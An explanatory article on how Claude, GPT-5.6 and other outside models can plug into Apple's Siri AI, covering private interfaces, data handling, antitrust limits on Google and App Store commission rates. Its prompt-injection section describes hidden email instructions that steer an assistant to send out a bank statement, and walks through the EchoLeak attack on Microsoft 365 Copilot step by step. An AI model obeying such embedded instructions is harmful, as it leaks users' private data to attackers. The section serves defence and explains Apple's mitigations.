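Siri can set a simple reminder without help, so using Claude gained the user nothing. Claude might be useful when the hard part is deciding what the reminder should be. Someone could ask Claude when to take a six-kilo turkey out of the freezer for lunch on Christmas Day, and Siri could set a reminder for that time. pdfu didn't show anything this complex.

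It's unclear whether Claude returned a reworded request for Siri's own model to interpret or a precise instruction with the title and time already filled in. In the first case, two models would interpret the request in turn, and either could get the time wrong.

pdfu also asked Claude, in the Siri app's conversation window, to make a CSV file. This is a plain text file that holds a table, with commas between the values, and spreadsheet programs can open it. Siri can't make one. Claude could do so without any help from Siri, since writing a CSV file is just a matter of writing text in the right format.

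Claude would have needed Siri's help with the reminder even if privacy weren't a concern, because a model running on Anthropic's servers can't write to the Reminders app on somebody's Mac without software on that Mac. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (2026) explains the division of work by privacy, because the reminder required access to a system app, and Apple may well have had that in mind too.

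Claude must have received the user's request, since it answered. The demonstration doesn't show what else Siri would send in a released version, such as earlier messages in the conversation or the contents of the screen. Apple could limit Claude to what the ChatGPT extension sends now.

Model Delegation is the feature found in Apple's code that most resembles the Extensions system Bloomberg reported in March. The user chooses a chatbot by name, and the chatbot answers within Siri. 男子ハック's *新しいSiri、「ChatGPT」や「Claude」に置き換え可能な設計か* (2026) reproduces pdfu's post, which refers to private hooks that "let apps add Siri Extensions". This fits Bloomberg's account, in which people would first install the chatbot's app. The Next Web wrote in June that Extensions would bring Claude and Gemini to Apple's devices without separate downloads, which now looks less likely.

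The reminder also goes a little beyond Bloomberg's reports, which didn't mention chatbots starting actions on the device.

### Inference Providing: another model runs Siri AI

For harder requests, Siri AI uses a server model, the custom version of Gemini, which runs within Private Cloud Compute, as Willison (2026) noted.

Inference Providing is a private interface that lets an app replace that server model with another company's model. ("Inference" means running a trained model to get a result.) In pdfu's second video, the replacement is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

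A language model produces text, so it can't search a mailbox or send a message by itself. Developers give it a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required details for each, such as the recipient and wording of a message. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that contains the tool's name and those details. Ordinary software reads the call, does the work and gives the model the result.

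A planner decides which tool calls a request needs and in what order. For harder requests in Siri AI, the server model does this by following Apple's instructions, called the planner prompt. *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Federico Viticci of MacStories, who found the name "agentic planner" in iOS 27's code for the software around the model.

In the demonstration, GPT-5.6 received Apple's planner prompt and tool definitions. The user asked it, in the Siri app, to find emails on a certain topic, summarise them with any action points, and send a message to one of the user's contacts. Suppose the emails were about a school trip and the contact was called Priya. The work would go roughly like this:

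1. Siri AI sends GPT-5.6 the request, together with Apple's instructions and the list of tools.
2. GPT-5.6 writes a tool call to search the user's mail for "school trip".
3. Apple's software on the device runs the search and returns the emails.
4. GPT-5.6 summarises them, picks out what the user still has to do, and writes a tool call to send this to Priya.
5. Apple's software sends the message through the Messages app and reports that it has gone.
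6. GPT-5.6 writes a final answer, and Siri shows it or reads it aloud.

With an older assistant, programmers would have had to plan for this whole task in advance. Here Apple needs to supply only the search and messaging tools, and the model works out how to combine them.

This kind of planning can fail on simple requests. In June, a developer on Apple's forum described a time-tracking app with one action that finds the running timer and another that edits it. The developer asked Siri to rename the current timer, which requires both actions. Siri ran the first, read out its result and stopped. The developer concluded from the logs that the planner ran only one action whenever that action included something for Siri to say. The same two actions worked together in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations by hand.

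GPT-5.6 had much more access in this demonstration than Claude had in the other. Claude received a request and returned a response, while GPT-5.6 could call Siri's tools repeatedly and read the results. Nicolas pointed out that those results can include personal data. For instance, the emails about the school trip would go to OpenAI, which raises privacy and security questions.

The user would see little of this, because Siri presents the answer in its usual window and voice. An onlooker might not know that OpenAI was involved. With Model Delegation, however, the user picks Claude or asks for it by name.

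The video gives no reason to think Apple has a tie-up with GPT-5.6, though TechSpot wrote that Apple had "yet to confirm the tie-up". pdfu wrote the extension and chose the model. According to Kolacz, the replies appeared in the logs on OpenAI's web platform, where any developer can buy access to the company's models, so pdfu probably used an ordinary account. 凤凰网's *苹果Siri AI可替换为Anthropic Claude或OpenAI ChatGPT* (2026) wrongly says that GPT-5.6 replaces Apple's on-device model. pdfu's post refers to the server model.

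Apple may intend Inference Providing only for internal use. Its engineers could compare several models on the same tasks or change suppliers without rebuilding Siri. 男子ハック suggests that Apple may have designed it with future outside models or European law in mind. Apple could have had more than one of these reasons, but it hasn't given any.

### The Foundation Models framework: Claude inside other apps

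Any developer can already build Claude into an iPhone app, and many have done so by connecting directly to Anthropic's servers. The Foundation Models framework makes this more convenient by giving developers one set of commands for working with different language models. The framework began with the model that runs on Apple's devices, and with iOS 27 Apple extended it to outside models such as Claude.

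On 8 June, the day of Apple's keynote, Anthropic announced a software package that connects Claude to the framework. Anthropic's *Building intelligent apps for Apple platforms with Claude in the Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study app that uses both companies' models. Apple's on-device model defines a term for a student. If the student asks why the term matters to the rest of the course, the app sends the question to Claude. Another example is a journaling app in which Apple's model suggests a topic each day and Claude looks for themes across months of entries.

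Apple's model can also prepare a request before it goes to Claude. The framework lets a developer specify the form of a reply, so a recipe app could have the on-device model turn "I've got about half a carton of cream left" into an ingredient and a quantity, then send Claude those two values instead of the whole sentence. This gives the developer tidier data, and less of what the user wrote may leave the phone.

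The app's developer decides what to send Claude. The app can also let Claude use the app's own tools. The recipe app, for example, might have a tool that adds cream to a shopping list. Claude would request the action, and the app's code would carry it out. Claude can't use Siri's tools this way, and it can't read the user's mail unless the app already has access to it and the developer passes it on. Anthropic's package also lets Claude search the web and run code to analyse data.

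The reply appears in the app, in whatever design the developer chooses. Users might see Claude's name, or might never learn which company's model wrote the reply. They can choose the model only if the developer lets them.

A developer needs an Anthropic API key, a code that identifies the account to charge. Apple's competing offer lets developers in its Small Business Program use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute without paying for server time, provided their apps have fewer than two million first-time downloads.

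Unlike Siri's private interfaces, the framework is public and documented, and apps can use it in iOS 27 today. It does not determine which chatbots Siri offers. Anthropic's announcement may have added to the confusion by inviting developers to "hand off to Claude", but that handoff takes place inside the developer's app.

### The November preview: Siri acts in other apps

On 3 November, with the first test versions of iOS 27.3, Apple let developers start connecting any app to Siri AI. Apple's examples, in the announcement Tsai quotes, were checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.

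Until then, Siri AI could act in other companies' apps mainly when they fitted a schema, Apple's template for a common kind of task. MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"* reports from Apple's online labs that the templates covered narrow areas such as calendars, reminders and messages, and that developers of other apps had to rely on set phrases that included the app's name. Jordan Morgan, a developer whom Tsai quotes, complained about having to squeeze apps "into boxes Apple picked".

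In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer had gone through Apple's videos and documentation to find out whether Siri AI would work with actions outside the templates, and had found the documentation ambiguous and in places contradictory. One document said that Siri AI worked "better" with actions that matched a template, which implied that it might work with others too.

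Under the new system, a developer can mark an app's actions as tools, and Siri AI's planner can call them just as it calls Apple's own. People won't always have to name the app. Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac gives the example of someone waiting for a taxi with the ride-sharing app showing the car's progress on the screen. If they say "change the ride address", Siri will apply the request to that app.

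An app can offer up to 40 tools. For longer tasks, the developer can add a skill, which is a text file that explains how to combine them. A travel app might have a skill for rebooking a missed connection, with instructions to look up the original ticket first and check the fare before changing anything. One skill can lead to up to 32 tool calls.

According to Viticci's reading of the test software, Siri's planner starts with only the names and descriptions of the available skills and loads a skill's full text when a request calls for it, so Siri doesn't have to process every app's instructions. Apple has included three of its own skills in the test version, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes.

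Apple has kept the templates and told developers in the labs that they remain the most reliable way to get Siri to respond, because Apple has already tested them. Even so, developers were pleased with the change. Greg Pierce had not expected it before Apple's next developer conference. Anders Borum called it "the obvious (if hard) thing", though he wanted a way to offer some actions only to Siri AI, without also listing them in Shortcuts.

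In this system, Siri AI's own model plans the task on Private Cloud Compute without an outside chatbot, and the app receives only what it needs to do its part. A restaurant app might get a date, a time and the number of guests. The app then makes the booking, and Siri shows the result in a small panel that the developer can design.

Apple's skills follow a specification that people also use with coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but a shared file format wouldn't connect Siri to another company's chatbot. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer quoted by Tsai, expects that any such agent could use the same files. If he's right, a developer could write one set of instructions for both Siri and Claude.

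Customers can't use these connections until Apple starts accepting the apps in spring 2027. That will probably be some months after the release of iOS 27.3, which MacStories expected in January. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the preview is restricted in the EU and has daily usage limits. According to a support document that MacStories quotes, people who reach Siri AI's daily limit will still be able to set a timer or send a simple text, but will have to wait or pay for a larger iCloud+ plan to make complex requests.

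The preview could still let users reach chatbots through Siri, because Apple offers it to "any app", which would include Claude's. Anthropic could, in principle, define an action that takes a question and returns Claude's answer. A user might then say "ask Claude what to plant in a shady garden" and get the reply in Siri's window. Claude would not appear in the "Ask…" menu, and Siri AI's own model would determine when to call the action and what to include in the question. Apple could also reject such an action when it reviews the app. If Apple allows it, users would get some of what Bloomberg described even if Apple never releases Extensions.

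### The four compared

The table is current as of 7 December 2026. Its answers for Model Delegation and Inference Providing come from pdfu's demonstrations, and Apple could change any of them before a release.

| | Who can use it now? | What does the outside model receive? | Who carries out actions? | What does the user see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Delegation | Nobody, for chatbots other than ChatGPT | The request; anything further is unknown | Siri, after Claude has interpreted the request; Claude writes text and files itself | Claude as a choice in Siri's "Ask…" menu, and its reply in Siri |
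| Inference Providing | No customers or App Store apps | The request, Apple's planner prompt, the tool definitions and the tools' results, which may include personal data | Apple's software, when the outside model calls a tool | Siri's usual window and voice |
| Foundation Models framework | Developers, and people who use their apps | Whatever the app's developer sends | The app | The app's own design, with or without the model's name |
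| November developer preview | Developers, for testing; App Store submissions open in spring 2027 | Nothing, because Siri AI's own model does the planning | The app, when Siri AI calls one of its tools | Siri, with a panel from the app |

### What the demonstrations prove

pdfu's videos are good evidence that both private interfaces exist in the finished software and work. Code often contains the remains of abandoned plans, and a name such as "Model Delegation" in a file would have shown only that somebody at Apple once worked on the idea. Getting a reminder out of Claude and a sent message out of GPT-5.6 takes a good deal of working machinery. The second video also shows that Apple's planner prompt and tools don't depend on one particular model. GPT-5.6 could follow them for at least one task with several steps, though Apple had built Siri AI around a version of Gemini.

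A few successful examples can't show how reliable this is, because pdfu chose which tasks to show, and a model that finds the right emails once may miss them the next time. Customers would also need features that a demonstration can do without, such as a clear way to give consent and a sensible response when the outside company's servers are down.

The number of articles about the videos adds little to the evidence because all the coverage goes back to pdfu's two posts. Kolacz and 男子ハック both credit MacRumors. Gurman's June report of the switched-off settings panel is better support because it relied on his own sources.

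Apple did not announce an Extensions system at its June conference, but some readers took the discovery as confirmation of an earlier announcement. Kolacz, for instance, wrote that it confirmed the Extensions system from the conference. The videos don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI helped, because a developer with access to their models could have built both demonstrations without either company knowing.

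Apple can also change or remove a private interface in any update without warning. It normally gives developers notice before changing or removing a public one, such as the Foundation Models framework, because doing so would break their apps.

### Why entitlements decide who gets in

To appear in Siri's menu on customers' phones, Anthropic's Claude app would need both the necessary code and an entitlement for Model Delegation. The operating system checks for an entitlement before it lets an app use a restricted feature. Kolacz and 凤凰网 both reported in September that Apple had not opened this entitlement to other companies.

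It isn't clear how pdfu got past this check. The Claude video shows a Mac, and Mac owners can turn off some of the system's protections for testing. A researcher could reasonably do that on a spare machine, but Anthropic could hardly ask its customers to.

An entitlement is separate from the App Store review that every app goes through. With the November preview, Apple has invited all developers to connect their apps and will review the results in spring. Model Delegation instead lets Apple decide beforehand which companies may take part. Apple could give the entitlement to any chatbot that meets published conditions, which would fit Bloomberg's report that companies wouldn't need separate deals. It could also negotiate with each company individually. The talks that Gurman reported with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are consistent with either approach.

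Apple has more reason to be careful with Inference Providing, because it would be embarrassed if another company's model sent the wrong message in Siri's voice. With Model Delegation, the chatbot answers under its own name, so a bad answer would embarrass its maker instead. If Apple opens one of the two interfaces, it is more likely to be Model Delegation.

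## What would happen to a user's data?

Suppose someone asks Siri to "summarise my sister's emails about the trip". If Siri AI does this alone, the emails stay on the phone or go to servers that Apple designed so that nobody else can read them. If the user gives the emails to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives them. In pdfu's second demonstration, another company's model replaced the server model behind Siri AI. Customers can't make that change, but if they could, that company would receive whatever Siri found in the mailbox.

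### Siri AI on its own

Siri AI can look for the emails in the phone's Spotlight index, which Apple (2026) names as one of the tools it draws on. A language model then has to read them. Apple built five models with Google for this generation of Apple Intelligence, and they run in three places:

| Where it runs | Models | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters; on the most capable devices also AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion | Dictation and expressive voices (Core Advanced) |
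| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's own chips | AFM 3 Cloud; ADM 3 Cloud for images | General server requests; making and editing images |
| Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and tasks that use tools |

Apple doesn't say which model would handle this request. The phone might be able to process two short emails itself, but Apple lists Siri AI among the features that rely on server models, according to 9to5Mac. Searching a mailbox also involves using tools, which Cloud Pro handles, so the sister's emails could easily end up in a Google data centre. No setting keeps Apple Intelligence on the device, as a product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, an Apple Developer Forums thread about how organisations can control these features.

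Apple holds Google's data-centre machines to the same privacy requirements as its own. These include the data deletion and outside inspection that Apple promised in 2024. Technical limits must also enforce the rules, administrators may not have special access to a running server, and it must be impossible to single out one person's requests. Apple, not Google, approves the software that the phone will trust.

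Google's data centre uses processors that seal off a program's memory from whoever operates the machine. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, so that nobody can secretly swap one. For parts that could leak data, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors. Requests pass through outside relays and carry no identity that Apple could trace to a person, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a report on a talk by Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić.

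When Apple announced this in June, it was still adding some of the protections to Google's machines and expected that work to continue through the summer. It promised an updated security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies hadn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they would use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), found the details "just a bit vague" but thought the system was probably good enough to keep both Google and Apple from accessing people's data.

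Some press accounts differ from Apple's documentation:

- The Blaze wrote before the release that Google would be able to "access, save, and track" what people told Siri. Apple designed the system to prevent exactly this.
- Willison at first understood that the Gemini-based models ran on Apple's own servers, and corrected this the same day.
- Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* described Cloud Pro as built for Apple hardware. It is the one model of the five that Apple optimised for NVIDIA's chips.

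In July, 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (2026) reported that iOS asks permission before some features send data to Google Cloud. Its examples were generating shapes in Apple's office apps and similar features in Freeform, a drawing app. These examples don't show whether Siri AI asks before it sends the contents of an email to Google Cloud.

### What Apple keeps

For requests to Private Cloud Compute, Apple may record the approximate size of the request and reply, the feature used and the time taken. It doesn't record the content or link these details to the user's account.

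Siri also has terms that predate Siri AI. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, Apple may keep transcripts of requests to Siri for up to two years and use them to improve its products. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. The phone may also send Apple the names and relationships in the user's contacts, so that Siri can identify "my sister". If these terms still apply, Apple could keep the request "summarise my sister's emails about the trip" even though its servers delete the emails and the summary.

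The older Siri treated data differently from the rest of Apple Intelligence. Magid (2025), in *AppleStorm*, a presentation for the security conference Black Hat, listed where each feature sent its data. Siri sent messaging data and the names of active apps to one of Apple's ordinary servers, while Writing Tools used Private Cloud Compute. Blocking the connection to Siri's server didn't break anything, which suggests Siri hadn't needed to send the data. Apple has since rebuilt Siri, so the new version may behave differently.

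With iOS 27, Apple also began asking users for permission to train its AI on their data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). In June, Apple had said it didn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

Users can see which requests left their device in the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, under Privacy & Security in Settings, and can export the report as a file. They can also limit what Siri AI can access. *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the digital rights group EFF, describes the new Siri as arguably more useful than the old one, but with deeper access to users' data.

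### Giving the emails to ChatGPT

ChatGPT can't search the user's mailbox through Siri. If the user says "ask ChatGPT to summarise my sister's emails about the trip", then under the documented terms Siri sends ChatGPT that sentence and whatever the user chooses to attach. To include the emails, the user would probably have to open them or save them as a document first, and then agree to share them.

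Unlike the older Siri, Siri AI doesn't let users turn off confirmation, even for plain text requests, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

Apple sends OpenAI the request and attachments, along with the user's time zone, country, device type and language, and the feature they are using. It hides the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, but shares a general location that OpenAI can use to prevent fraud and comply with the law.

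What OpenAI may do next depends on whether the user has connected a ChatGPT account:

- **Without an account**, OpenAI must use the emails only to answer the request. It may not train its models on them, and it may not store them or its reply unless the law requires it to. It receives nothing tied to the user's Apple account.
- **With an account**, OpenAI's own privacy policy and the user's ChatGPT settings apply. OpenAI may save the emails and the summary in the user's chat history and use them to train its models.

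Someone who signs in to get a better model may give up some privacy. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* says users can turn off training in their account settings. OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy also applies if someone starts a conversation through Siri without an account and continues it in the ChatGPT app.

Apple also learns a little about these exchanges, such as how many requests a user makes and how long the replies are. If a user has agreed to help improve Siri, Apple may store much more, including recordings and transcripts of everything they ask ChatGPT through Siri, according to its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. Apple might then keep a request that OpenAI has to discard.

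The sister doesn't get a say in any of this, although she wrote the emails.

### Another company's model behind Siri

With the ChatGPT handoff, the user chooses what to share. If an outside model ran Siri AI, its searches would determine what data was shared.

The model has to read the emails before it can tell which ones matter. If a search for the sister's name and "trip" found twelve messages, the outside company would receive all twelve, including one with her passport number and one that is mostly about her divorce. If the model then checked the user's calendar for clashes, the company would receive those appointments too. The user might see only a three-line summary and not know how much data had left the phone.

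Private Cloud Compute wouldn't protect the emails on the other company's servers. Crosley reports in *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* that Apple's staff made this clear to developers who want to use Claude or Gemini in their own apps. Those developers have to read the provider's terms and tell their users where the data goes. Apple hasn't published any terms for replacing Siri's server model. OpenAI's usual developer terms presumably applied in pdfu's demonstration.

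Apple could require another company to run its model inside Private Cloud Compute, where Apple runs the model it built with Google. The user's emails would then have much the same protection as they do now. This would be more work for the other company than adding a feature to its app, and the company would have to trust Apple's system with its model.

### When an email gives the orders

A language model receives the user's request and the text of the emails together, and it can mistake instructions in an email for the user's. Suppose the sister forwarded a hotel's newsletter, and someone had hidden a line in it telling AI assistants to find the latest bank statement and send it to a certain address. A person would ignore the line or never notice it, but a model might follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone, only a way to get text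 to the model.

If the model can only write, the worst result is usually a misleading summary, but a model that can also act is more dangerous. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session for developers, describes two kinds of attack. An attacker might change the details of something the user wanted, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Or the attacker might change the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the model instead opens a web page whose address contains the email's text, which the website's owner can then read in the site's records.

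Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of an assistant being able to read private data, take in text from strangers, and send information out. Siri AI can do all three. Green points out that private servers don't solve this, because they will process a malicious instruction as accurately and privately as a legitimate one.

Green also worries about leaks that happen without an attacker. An assistant booking a dinner for six might send a search engine thirty facts about the guests when it only needed to send their allergies and the date. A reader replied that Siri AI's models have no direct access to the internet and rely on a web index that Apple maintains, but the reader couldn't supply sources. If this is right, ordinary searches would reveal less to outsiders than Green feared, but Siri AI could still send data out in messages.

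Researchers have shown that such attacks work on real products. In 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads people's work email and documents. The researchers named it EchoLeak. Scientific American describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sent the victim one email with hidden instructions.
2. The victim later asked Copilot about something unrelated.
3. Copilot picked up the instructions and followed them.
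4. The software automatically loaded an image, and the stolen data went out with that request.

The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Apple's own models have failed a test too. *Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (Milan, 2026) reported in April that RSAC Research had manipulated the model that runs on Apple's devices by combining prompt injection with tricks involving unusual text characters. The attack succeeded in about three-quarters of 100 attempts, according to ABC Tech's *Is Apple Intelligence on your iPhone really secure?* (2026). However, an attacker would have to do more than manipulate the model to steal an email, and the test predates Siri AI. Scientific American noted that no independent researchers had tested Siri AI in ordinary use when Apple announced it in June.

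### Apple's defences

Apple's engineers told developers that solving indirect prompt injection is still "an active research area". They recommended several ways to limit the damage and said that Apple had used some of them in Siri AI:

- **Removing sensitive details.** Software can take out a passport number before the model sees the email. The model can't leak what it never received.
- **Marking untrusted text.** Labels around the email tell the model not to treat it as instructions. This helps, but a cleverly worded attack may get past it.
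- **Asking the user.** Before a risky action, Siri asks for confirmation. The system considers the kind of action, such as deleting photos or sending data out, and what is happening on the device at the time. If the user declines, nothing happens.
- **Requiring an unlocked phone.** This stops someone who picks up a locked phone from using Siri to carry out sensitive actions. App developers can make Apple's standard rules stricter but can't relax them, according to Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*.

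The last two are the most dependable because ordinary code enforces them, and the wording of an email cannot change what that code does. Confirmation still depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. Someone who approves ten harmless messages a day may well approve the eleventh without checking the recipient.

These checks would probably also work with an outside model, since Apple's software would still carry out the actions. They could stop the model from forwarding the sister's emails to a stranger, but the model's maker would still receive the emails as soon as the phone returned the search results. Marking untrusted text might work better with some models than others, so Apple would have to test each one.

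A handoff to Claude carries less risk, but pdfu's reminder shows it may still carry some. If Siri acts on what Claude returns, an instruction hidden in a shared email could affect what Siri does. In its argument with EU regulators, Apple has cited the wider danger of giving rival assistants deep access to personal data.

### What Apple hasn't settled for other chatbots

Apple's privacy terms for Apple Intelligence, dated 14 September 2026, now refer to "Apple Intelligence Extensions" in the plural, and OpenAI instructs Siri AI users to turn on ChatGPT from an Extensions menu in Settings. Apple promises one protection for all extensions, which is that the exportable report will include requests sent to them from features such as Siri and Image Playground. Users can see these requests in the report only after they have been sent, and the report doesn't restrict what a chatbot company may do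 with the data.

The strictest rules for ChatGPT apply when people use it without an account. Apple hasn't said whether Anthropic and Google would have to accept the same rules for Claude and Gemini, and those companies might require an account anyway. Bloomberg reported that companies could join without negotiating separate deals, so Apple would need to put any such rules in its general developer terms or attach them to the entitlement.

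Hiding the user's IP address could also be harder. Today, Siri sends the request to OpenAI. Extensions, as Bloomberg described them, would work through installed apps, which can normally contact their makers' servers directly. Apple could route these requests through its own relay, but it hasn't announced plans to do so.

Apple's privacy terms for ChatGPT and for Apple Intelligence set no age limits. If Siri offered several chatbots, Apple would have to decide whether a child's access depended on each company's minimum age, the app's App Store age rating or a parent's settings.

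As for wrong answers, Apple hasn't published the disclaimer for outside models that Bloomberg reported in May. The disclaimer would be easy to apply to a bad summary that appears under Claude's name. It is less clear who would be responsible if Claude misread the date of the sister's flight and Siri then set a reminder for the wrong day.

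## Why would Apple want rival chatbots in Siri, and why has it held them back?

Google's models already underlie Siri AI. Under the plan Bloomberg reported in March, Google's Gemini chatbot would also be one of the rivals people could ask instead of Siri. Apple would be paying Google for help with its own assistant while offering Google's chatbot alongside it. Apple has a similar relationship with Samsung, which makes screens for the iPhone and sells phones that compete with it.

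### What Apple buys from Google

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement on Google's blog (Google, 2026). Under the agreement, Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. They would help run future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri due that year. Apple said it had evaluated Google's technology and chosen it as "the most capable foundation".

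Apple and Google didn't disclose their terms when they confirmed the deal in January, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), which repeated the usual figure of about $1 billion a year. That figure comes from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), which relied on unnamed people and appeared two months earlier, while the companies were still finalising the deal. It is therefore what Apple reportedly planned to pay, and the final amount could differ. The Financial Times reported that the agreement is a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

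In January, Fortune (2026) reported a theory that Apple chose Google because Google owns its cloud and could perhaps offer guarantees about privacy and intellectual property that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't match. Fortune also suggested that Google might get a share of the revenue when people shop through the new Siri. The joint statement doesn't mention such an arrangement.

Apple's executives have been careful to distinguish Siri AI from Google's own assistant. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the Australian technology site EFTM that some people thought Siri AI was a rewrapped Gemini app. He said Apple had used some of the outputs of Google's most advanced model to create "entirely new models" (*Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI*, 2026). This sounds like distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, though Joswiak didn't use the word.

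Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, was blunter. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers," he said at a session reported in Stuff's *Apple says the new Siri is not a separate chatbot* (2026). He added that Siri AI doesn't rely on Google Search for its knowledge. Both men had an interest in playing down Google's part, but what they said is compatible with the joint statement, because Apple's models can be based on Gemini without being the ones Google offers to the public.

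When Siri AI answers a question, it does so under Apple's name and privacy terms, and the user needs no Google account. If the user could pick Gemini from Siri's menu, Google's chatbot would answer under its own name and probably under Google's terms. The user might have to sign in to Google, could perhaps continue the conversation in the Gemini app, and might one day pay Google for a subscription. Google has Apple as a customer through Siri AI, and could also gain iPhone owners as customers through the Gemini app.

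### What a US court lets Google do

A court ruling limits the deals Google can make for that second kind of access. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolised online search. He issued his decision on remedies on 2 September 2025 and the final judgment on 5 December. The remedies last six years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). Mehta included generative AI in the remedies because it had become a possible competitor to search, though it was virtually absent when the case began in 2020.

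The Justice Department, which brought the case, summarised the main rule. Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, a set of course materials, reprints the court's more detailed list of banned conditions. Suppose that Google wanted to pay Apple to put Gemini at the top of Siri's "Ask…" menu:

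- Google could offer the money. A passage of the ruling that Techdirt quotes allows payments for "preloading or placement" of Google's AI products.
- Google couldn't require Apple to leave out Claude or ChatGPT.
- Google couldn't make Apple's share of search revenue depend on Apple also accepting Gemini.
- Google couldn't make the payments depend on Apple keeping Gemini there for more than a year. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) explained that yearly renegotiation would give rivals, especially AI companies, a regular chance to compete for the best positions.

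The plaintiffs had wanted to go further and ban nearly all search-related payments to companies such as Apple, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Techdirt doubted that the milder rule would change much, since Google can outbid everyone else. Apple's legal position is still fairly comfortable because it can promote or add other companies' chatbots even while Google Search remains the default in Safari, according to 9to5Mac.

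The ruling binds Google and doesn't oblige Apple to offer any chatbot. It also probably doesn't apply to the January agreement, because the court's list covers products that Google distributes to the public, and Apple uses the Gemini-based models under its own name. That would explain how the companies could announce a multiyear deal five weeks after the judge imposed a one-year limit.

### How much commission could Apple earn?

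Thurrott's *Now Apple Plans to Open Up Siri to Third-Party AI* presents revenue as the obvious motive for the plan reported in March. If more people discovered chatbots through Siri, Apple could take a cut of the subscriptions they bought. This is a commentator's inference, but it can be checked against Apple's commission rates.

Under Apple's standard terms, set out in *Auto-renewable subscriptions*, a developer receives 70% of the price during a subscriber's first year and 85% after that, minus taxes. On a $20-a-month chatbot plan, Apple would keep $6 a month in the first year and $3 a month after that.

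In the US, a chatbot company can avoid this by linking from its app to a payment page on its own website. It must still offer Apple's payment system alongside the link. Apple currently takes nothing from purchases made through these links because of a long dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite.

Epic sued in 2020, after Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly sided with Apple but found that it had broken California law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay, as The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding* recounts. In 2021 she ordered Apple to allow links. Apple allowed them in January 2024 but charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a user tapping a link, or 12% for subscriptions in their second year. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt of her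 order and barred it from charging any commission on those purchases.

An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). Apple may charge again once Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate. In August, Apple proposed 15% for standard apps and 10% for subscription renewals, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent* (2026). Small businesses would pay 5%, but a company earning more than $1 million a year from the App Store wouldn't qualify. Epic says Apple's own numbers support a rate of zero.

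The table applies each set of rates to the $20 plan, before tax. It applies the proposed 10% renewal rate from the second year, following Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals*.

| How a US subscriber pays | Apple's share per month, first year | Apple's share per month, later years | Apple's total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, through Apple | $6.00 | $3.00 | $108.00 |
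| Through a link in the app, under the current rules | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Through a link, at the rates Apple proposed in August 2026 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $60.00 |
| Through a link, at the rates Apple charged before April 2025 | $5.40 | $2.40 | $93.60 |
| On the company's website, without using a link in the app | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The current zero fee may not last. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, thinks new fees are very likely, perhaps with rules against displaying a link more prominently than Apple's own payment option or offering a lower price through the link. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding on 11 January 2027. Epic argues that Apple broke the spirit of the 2021 order, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). If Apple wins, it may be able to charge something closer to the old rates. Fees differ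 outside the US. In the EU, for example, Apple moved all developers to a single new set of business terms on 1 October (Apple, 2026).

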